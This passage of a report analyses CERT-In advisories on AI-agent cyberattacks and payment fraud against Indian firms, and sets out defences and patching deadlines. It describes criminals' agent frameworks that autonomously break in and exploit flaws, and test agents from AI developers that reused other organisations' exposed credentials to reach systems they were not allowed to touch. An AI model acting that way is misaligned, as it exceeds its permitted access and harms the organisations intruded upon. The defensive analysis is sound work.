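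The damage is just as unclear. CERT-In mentions unauthorised access to systems and data, so at least some of the attacks succeeded. It also uses the broader phrase "activity directed at" these organisations, which could include a scan that found nothing. None of the three news agencies reports how many organisations the attackers breached, what they took or whether they stopped any service from working.

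CERT-In also did not say how much money was lost to the payment fraud or who was responsible, according to Business Standard's *CERT-In flags unauthorised payment transactions, warns of AI cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report. Webindia123 reports that CERT-In named none of the affected organisations.

*Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that on September 10 Amazon's researchers discovered a publicly accessible server running Cairn, one of the four frameworks CERT-In later named. They could read the operator's prompts and the history of the operation. The operator had given Cairn the addresses of systems at East Asian universities and told it to gain access, and the agents chose the steps themselves. Despite these records, the researchers had little idea of the intrusion's purpose.

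Much of the agents' work failed. One attempt failed after 148 actions over 16 hours, according to Greig. In another, the agents spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 credential combinations without success. But Prokerala's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026) reports that against one target, they went from studying a medical imaging application to placing files on its server in about 11 minutes. They used a flaw that Amazon was highly confident had been unknown. Amazon attributed the operation, with only moderate confidence, to a China-linked attacker it did not identify.

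A victim that reconstructed the successful break-in from its own logs might report an attack lasting 11 minutes, because the 16 hours of failure would appear mainly in the records of the attacker and of a target that had kept the attacker out. Timelines drawn only from successful break-ins therefore make agents look faster than they usually are. The failed attempts also gave defenders a chance to notice the attack, since 30,000 guesses in six hours, or about 5,000 an hour, is far more than students forgetting their passwords would produce.

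The instruction to gain access doesn't show whether the operator wanted research data, computing power or something to sell. CERT-In's analysts may have the same difficulty, especially if they can see only the traffic reaching a victim and not the attacker's prompts.

Motive also affects whether these intrusions count as crimes, since section 66 of the Information Technology Act covers only dishonest or fraudulent acts. Section 70 makes unauthorised access a crime regardless of motive, but only if the government has declared the computer a "protected system", a status meant for critical infrastructure. Most companies and universities do not have such systems.

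### Did the payment thieves use AI?

IANS merged CERT-In's two findings when it reported that criminals were increasingly using AI-powered tools "to manipulate business payment workflows and execute unauthorised transactions". CERT-In's account of the payment fraud does not mention AI, and CERT-In introduces the framework attacks with the words "In separate threat-hunting activities". CERT-In learned of the fraud from reports it received and found the frameworks itself.

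IANS also reports that the criminals were targeting Java and PHP, programming languages that it says support 70% of the internet. Neither CERT-In's description of the fraud nor KBY Technologies' summary of the five techniques mentions a programming language. The portal's programming language would make little difference to the thief in the textbook example, who used the ordinary screen for editing suppliers.

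Other outlets keep the findings apart. ANI, in Webindia123's version, attributes the AI finding to "separate investigations", and Reuters reports it as something CERT-In "also" said. KBY Technologies concludes that it cannot tell whether the fraud and the AI-driven intrusions are one campaign or two, but its headline sounds like it describes one operation, because it says attackers are changing payment records and then adds that agentic tools "Are Doing the Reconnaissance".

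CERT-In's earlier advisories may have made the mistake easier. In October, Hindustan Times accurately wrote of "two kinds of AI attacker", because both of CERT-In's categories then involved AI agents. In the November 20 advisory, CERT-In defined one category by what the attackers wanted and the other by the tools they used, so a reader who expected two more kinds of AI attack would misread it. The categories can also overlap, since a thief who used a framework to reach a payment portal and then changed a supplier's record would belong in both.

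CERT-In did not mention AI in connection with the payment fraud. Sixteen days earlier, it had said that the attackers of financial firms used publicly available AI tools to automate break-ins, CNA reported. If it had similar evidence about the altered records, it would probably have said so.

So far there is no public evidence that AI played any part in the record-altering fraud, but it can't be ruled out. CERT-In has described what the attackers did to the records but not how they first got access to change them, and an agent could have found the password. The agency's understanding may also change, as it did between October and November with the attacks on financial firms.

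### Counting AI-enabled crime

Suppose the police record 20 thefts in one quarter with good evidence that an AI agent took part, and 50 frauds committed by altering records with no such evidence. Someone who relies on reports like IANS's would count all 70 as AI crimes. In the next quarter, the thefts stay at 20 but the frauds rise to 80. That person's count rises by about 43%, to 100, although the number of crimes with good evidence of AI involvement hasn't changed.

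Such a count could lead a government to fund the wrong defence. The government might buy software that detects AI-driven scanning when the department in the textbook example needed a clerk to phone the printer about its new bank account. The count would also distort loss estimates, for instance if someone treated all of the 300 crore rupees that Madhyamam reported stolen from NBFCs as AI crime.

The error spreads easily because other outlets republish stories from IANS, a news agency. Five websites carrying the same sentence can look like five independent reports. AI incident databases that rely on news coverage can then record the fraud as an AI attack, and researchers may cite those databases without seeing CERT-In's wording.

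Counts of AI-driven intrusions can also be too low. An agent that logs in with a valid password may leave the victim no evidence that an agent was involved. A finance clerk reporting a diverted payment knows the amount and the receiving account, but probably not how the intruder got the password. If nobody investigates the break-in, the case is recorded as ordinary fraud.

The reporting rules could also lead to double counting. According to Webindia123, CERT-In asks organisations to report unauthorised transactions promptly through the National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal or the 1930 helpline, as well as reporting to CERT-In within six hours. One theft can therefore appear in two sets of figures, perhaps as an AI-driven intrusion in one and a payment fraud in the other.

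CERT-In could avoid most of these errors by recording whether investigators had confirmed the use of AI, found good evidence against it or been unable to tell. The payment frauds in its November 20 advisory would go under "unable to tell" unless CERT-In has unpublished evidence. Recording which steps an agent carried out would also help. If an agent stole a password and a person used it to change a supplier's bank details, "AI-enabled" is a fair label for the password theft, but the department lost its money because nobody checked the new account number.

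## The weaknesses exploited and the defences advised

Both the test agents and the criminals got into Indian systems without needing a new kind of attack. CERT-In found that "the root weaknesses are conventional" in all the recent incidents in which an AI agent was the attacker. Security auditors were reporting most of these weaknesses long before AI agents existed, and most of the advice for fixing them is also old.

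### Credentials left in the open

The New Indian Express reported that the weaknesses included credentials and keys in source code, public repository histories and configuration files. When a programmer writes a database password into an app's code, anyone who can read the code can also read the database. In a private repository that means colleagues and contractors, but one of them may copy the code to a personal account or make the repository public by mistake.

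Repository histories can also expose passwords, because they keep earlier versions of each file so that programmers can undo mistakes. If a programmer deletes a database password from a file, staff who check the current version will see nothing wrong, but an outsider who reads the history can still copy the password from an older version. The reliable remedy is to change the password on the database itself, which makes every old copy useless.

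A configuration file holds the settings a program reads when it starts. These often include a database's address, an account name and a password, which an intruder can use to find and open the database. A mistake in setting up a web server can let anyone download the file.

These lapses matter more once attackers use agents to look for them. Searching thousands of old file versions for one forgotten password is tedious, and a human thief would often give up and try another company. An agent can do it in the background, so a password that has sat in a public repository for years without causing harm may soon be found and used.

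### Broad cloud roles and forgotten systems

Permissive cloud roles make a small break-in larger. For example, a program that shrinks customers' identity photos needs to read only one folder. If an administrator lets it read all the company's storage, an intruder who takes over the program can also read loan files stored there.

Companies tend to give programs overly broad roles because the excess permissions cause no trouble until an intruder finds them. When a role is too narrow, the program stops working and someone soon complains to the administrator.

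Kanchwala reports that CERT-In advises businesses to remove unused applications, so these were probably among the weaknesses too. For example, a website that a lender built for a festival offer two years ago may still be connected to the customer database. Nobody updates it, and the employee who built it may have left.

CERT-In's November findings on financial firms also include test systems that outsiders could reach, flaws in applications, and credentials that worked on both test and live systems. I4C, the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre, warned of badly secured complaint pages. In the frauds outside finance, CERT-In found gaps in checks on payments and changed records. These gaps let someone who already has access profit from it, but would not let an outsider in.

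### Where each measure interrupts an attack

In October CERT-In gave separate advice to AI developers and businesses. A company planning its defences may find it more useful to sort the measures by attack stage, because a later measure can still work after an earlier one has failed. The table also includes measures from the May blueprint and the November warnings.

| Stage | Measures | Attackers affected |
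| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking for a way in | Find and replace exposed credentials; remove unused applications | Both kinds |
| Looking for a way in | Patch known software flaws | Mainly criminals |
| Logging in | Require a second proof of identity; store programs' credentials securely | Both kinds |
| Moving between systems | Limit cloud roles; keep test and live systems apart | Both kinds |
| Taking money | Check payments and changed records independently; keep watch at weekends | Criminals |
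| Coming back | Repair everything the intruder touched and verify the repairs | Both kinds |
| Any stage | Isolate AI tests; disclose intrusions promptly | Test agents |

Patching appears as a measure mainly against criminals because their frameworks can write exploits for known flaws. The disclosed test agents got in with exposed credentials and settings, and CERT-In does not mention a software flaw in its description of those cases.

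A company can begin by searching its own code for exposed credentials, as an attacker would. Scanning programs, several of them free, look for text that resembles a password or key, and any credentials they find need to be replaced. The company also needs an inventory of everything it has connected to the internet, including systems that a department set up without telling anyone. CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) recommends updating this inventory continuously.

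The usual defence at login is multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. CERT-In wants it in place for critical systems within the first week. It works well against stolen employee passwords, but many of the credentials found in source code belong to programs, which have no phone for the second check. For those, CERT-In recommends "secrets management", which generally means keeping credentials in a protected store that releases them only to approved programs. Programmers then don't need to write passwords into files.

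Once an intruder is inside, narrow permissions and barriers between systems limit the damage. For an AI developer, the advice to separate test and live systems means that an agent under evaluation should not be able to reach anybody's live systems. For a lender, it means that a test system should contain no real customer data and no credential that works elsewhere. This protects the lender from both kinds of attacker, whatever the AI companies do.

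For the later stage of payment, CERT-In told organisations in November to verify the business records behind a payment and the authority for making it, as well as the request itself. A clerk can do this by phoning any supplier whose bank account has changed, on a number obtained outside the payment portal. Suppliers rarely change banks, so this would mean only a few calls a month. Lenders cannot phone every new borrower, so I4C's advice to block payouts until every earlier step is complete suits them better.

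The round-the-clock monitoring that CERT-In advises helps at weekends only if the person on duty can act on an alarm. A lender could authorise this person in advance to suspend all payouts for an hour without asking a manager. Some borrowers would get their money late, but that is much less harmful than losing several crore rupees.

### Measures that only AI developers can take

CERT-In asked AI developers and research teams to restrict their agents' network access and to use fake credentials in tests, according to Kanchwala. If a test requires an agent to find and use a password, the developer can plant one that opens only a practice system. CERT-In also wanted developers to block agents from reusing other organisations' credentials, which some test agents had done.

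Each run of an agent should have its own short-lived identity, and developers should keep tamper-resistant logs. Together these would let a developer tell an Indian company which run opened its files and when. Expiry also limits what a later run can do with access left over from an earlier one.

Finally, CERT-In asked developers to report any intrusion promptly to CERT-In and the affected organisation. Prompt notice lets the organisation replace the credential before a criminal finds it.

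None of this restrains criminals. An AI company that sees a customer attacking an Indian lender could warn the lender, but that is separate from supervising the AI company's own tests.

An Indian company cannot control how carefully a foreign developer runs its tests, so it benefits more from securing its own credentials than from relying on disclosure. AI companies cannot remove every exposed password from the internet, but they can stop their own agents from using them.

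### The patching deadlines

CERT-In published its blueprint on May 25, 2026, almost five months before it reported the criminal campaign. The blueprint set deadlines for dealing with software flaws based on how serious the flaw is, where the affected system sits and whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

| Flaw | Action | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already exploited by attackers, on internet-facing and "crown-jewel" systems | Contain immediately, then patch, mitigate or remove the exposure | 12 hours "where feasible" |
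| Critical, on a system exposed to outsiders | Patch, mitigate or remove the exposure | 1 day |
| Already exploited by attackers, on an internal system | Patch or mitigate, unless other controls are in place and documented | 1 day |
| Critical, on a high-value internal system | Patch or mitigate | 3 days |
| High severity | Patch or mitigate, according to risk | 5 days |
| No patch available | Temporary protection | Until a fix is available |

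"Crown jewels" are the systems whose loss would hurt an organisation most, such as a lender's payment server. Mitigating a flaw means making it harder to exploit without removing it.

In April, CERT-In asked organisations to fix critical flaws within 24 hours. In the blueprint, it halved this to 12 hours for the most dangerous cases but allowed three days for critical flaws on internal systems. The longer limit makes sense because an outsider usually has to get past something else before reaching an internal system, though this is a less safe assumption if exposed passwords are letting intruders in.

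CERT-In calls the blueprint's deadlines "indicative". The deadline for critical flaws in internet-exposed systems is 12 hours, and an organisation can meet it without a patch by mitigating the flaw or taking the system off the internet. The Hacker News made the blueprint sound more demanding than it is by describing it as "requiring" organisations to patch these flaws within 12 hours where feasible.

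The Hacker News counts the 12 hours from when somebody flags the flaw, but CERT-In's table gives no starting point. A lender may learn of a flaw hours or days after the software's maker announced it. Counting from the announcement would be safer, since an attacker can start studying a patch as soon as it comes out.

If there is no patch, CERT-In suggests isolating the system, restricting who can use it, monitoring it more closely or turning off the affected feature. It also mentions web application firewalls, which can block requests to a website that look like attempts to exploit the flaw. These measures are stopgaps until a patch is available. A firewall can miss an attack written in an unfamiliar way, which is a concern when the attacker's software rewrites its scripts after each failure. Disconnecting the system is more reliable but stops the work it does.

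A lender may have more flaws than its staff can fix, so CERT-In recommends ranking them. Its suggested aids include lists of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a given flaw soon. Both rely heavily on evidence from past attacks. If agents shorten the time between a flaw's announcement and its first use in an attack, a firm that waits for a flaw to be listed before fixing it will more often be among the early victims.

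The deadlines also do not clearly cover exposed credentials, the weakness at the top of the October list. CERT-In's table sets deadlines for "vulnerabilities", and a password in a public repository may not count as one, although the blueprint mentions weak identities and misconfigurations elsewhere. An exposed credential to a live system is at least as dangerous as a flaw that criminals are already exploiting, so a sensible firm would put it in the 12-hour group.

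### What the experts recommended

The executives Business Standard quoted on the October advisory thought it showed that companies still could not fully see activity on their own networks, even with the latest technology. That conclusion is fair, though it also benefits companies that sell monitoring software.

Ganesh Iyer, who runs the Indian and South Asian business of the security company Trellix, advised businesses that use AI-powered defences to ask for concrete evidence that the product can recognise the misuse of a valid credential and follow activity across systems in real time. A buyer can test this before paying. With the company's permission, an employee could log in with a genuine password from an unfamiliar computer at night, open a few hundred test records and see whether anyone gets an alert.

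Sunil Sharma of Sophos recommended that companies test their incident response at 2 am. Many companies have a written plan that works only if the right people are awake. A rehearsal costs almost nothing and might show that the manager who can suspend payouts switches off their phone at night, or that the bank's emergency number reaches a recorded message.

Atul Arya would let a company's own AI agents act freely only on low-risk tasks that are easy to undo, and the same rule would suit automated defences. Software could pause a suspicious payment without human approval, because a person can release it an hour later, whereas money that has reached a mule account may be gone. In its blueprint, CERT-In similarly recommends automation with human approval for critical actions. A lender that applies this too strictly, and makes its software wait for approval before pausing anything, gives thieves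 more time.

Jaydeep Singh of Kaspersky told the Press Trust of India that organisations should treat AI agents as part of their attack surface "from day one", Kanchwala reports. An attack surface is everything an attacker could try to get in through. Like Arya's rule, this advice is mainly useful for a company's own agents.

### Can small firms comply?

A small firm may be unable to meet CERT-In's deadlines. Suppose a lender has three technical employees who work from nine to six, Monday to Friday, and news of a flaw that attackers are exploiting is equally likely to arrive at any hour of the week. The office would be closed for the whole of a 12-hour deadline if the news arrived during 63 of the week's 168 hours, or 37.5% of the time. Most of those hours fall at the weekend, when the payment thieves prefer to operate.

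Installing a patch can be risky even during office hours. A large bank can test it first on a copy of its systems, but a small lender may not have one. If the patch breaks the loan software, the lender can't make loans until the supplier helps. The lender may also be unable to patch software that the supplier runs for it.

Lokmat Times' *CERT-In warns of rising AI-driven cyber threats amid ‘Mythos’ concerns* reports that CERT-In acknowledged in its April advisory that micro, small and medium enterprises are particularly vulnerable because they have limited security infrastructure and resources. But the agency also urged them to install advanced threat detection, monitor their networks continuously and keep detailed logs. Continuous monitoring is one of the most expensive defences a small firm could buy. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes almost four employees working 45 hours a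 week, before allowing for holidays and illness, and the lender in the example has only three employees to do everything.

The interim measures remove much of the objection to the 12-hour deadline. A firm that cannot patch a server on a Saturday night can disconnect it and patch it on Monday. This requires one person on call who receives the warnings and knows which server to disconnect. The three employees could take turns being on call, which costs much less than a night shift.

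However, a small lender whose only product is an app loses a weekend's business each time it disconnects, and a few false alarms would tempt its owner to ignore the next warning. The lender could reduce the loss by preparing a limited service in advance, perhaps one that still accepts loan applications but makes no payouts until Monday.

In its blueprint, CERT-In asks organisations to apply its recommendations according to their risks and how critical their operations are, in three phases over 60 days. The first week is for basics such as identifying important systems, patching the worst flaws and turning on logging. Attack simulations come in the second month. A small firm would probably struggle with the later work, but it has an advantage in the first week because it may have only ten systems to list, while a large bank has thousands.

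CERT-In publishes a separate guide, *15 Elemental Cyber Defense Controls for Micro, Small, and Medium Enterprises*, for firms that find a 38-page blueprint too much. The shorter list is useful as long as small lenders do not assume they need less protection. A lender with twenty employees can send crores through its payment API, so a thief using an agent has no reason to pass it over because of its size.

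Small firms therefore have good reason to object to round-the-clock monitoring and rapid patching as CERT-In describes them, but much less reason to object to the measures that would have helped most in the October incidents. A three-person team can search its code for passwords, replace any it finds, shut down an old website and reduce a cloud role's permissions within a few days, mostly with tools it already has.

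Larger organisations are best placed to fill the remaining gap. A software supplier that serves two hundred lenders can patch once for all of them, and several small firms could share a monitoring service. Banks could also set lower default limits on weekend payouts for small lenders and raise them on request, which would cap the loss even at a firm whose other defences were poor.

The six-hour reporting rule, which CERT-In repeats in the blueprint, is not flexible in the same way, but a firm can send a short first report before it understands what happened.

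### Why repaired firms were breached again

CERT-In blamed the repeat attacks on incomplete repairs but did not say what the victims had missed. The weaknesses it listed suggest several ways a conscientious firm could leave repairs incomplete.

The most likely mistake is to fix only the weakness that the intruder used. Suppose a lender finds that thieves got in with a password from a configuration file, and it changes that password. The thieves also copied the seven other passwords in the file, and a framework that saved the file can try them all within seconds. If the staff have a 90% chance of properly replacing each of the eight, independently of the rest, they have only a 43% chance of replacing them all.

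Changing a password may not end an intruder's access. Some systems let users stay logged in for days after a password change, and the intruder may also have created a new account with an ordinary-looking name. A software patch may not end the access either, because it closes the original hole without removing anything the intruder has installed.

Business pressure makes these mistakes more likely. A lender that replaces the credential for its payment API has to update every program that uses it, and payouts stop if it misses one. Staff may put off replacing that credential until a quieter day, although it is the one the thieves most want. Staff may also stop investigating once loans are going out again.

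CERT-In advises organisations that confirm unauthorised access to treat their systems as compromised until forensic checks clear them, Kanchwala reports. Its May blueprint had already recommended checking repairs by scanning again, attempting another penetration test and reviewing the settings.

The firm has to list every credential the intruder could have seen, including those in old versions of its code, and replace them all. Someone who took no part in the repair should then try each old credential to confirm that it fails. A second scan alone would not be enough, because vulnerability scanners mostly look for flawed software, not stolen passwords that still work.
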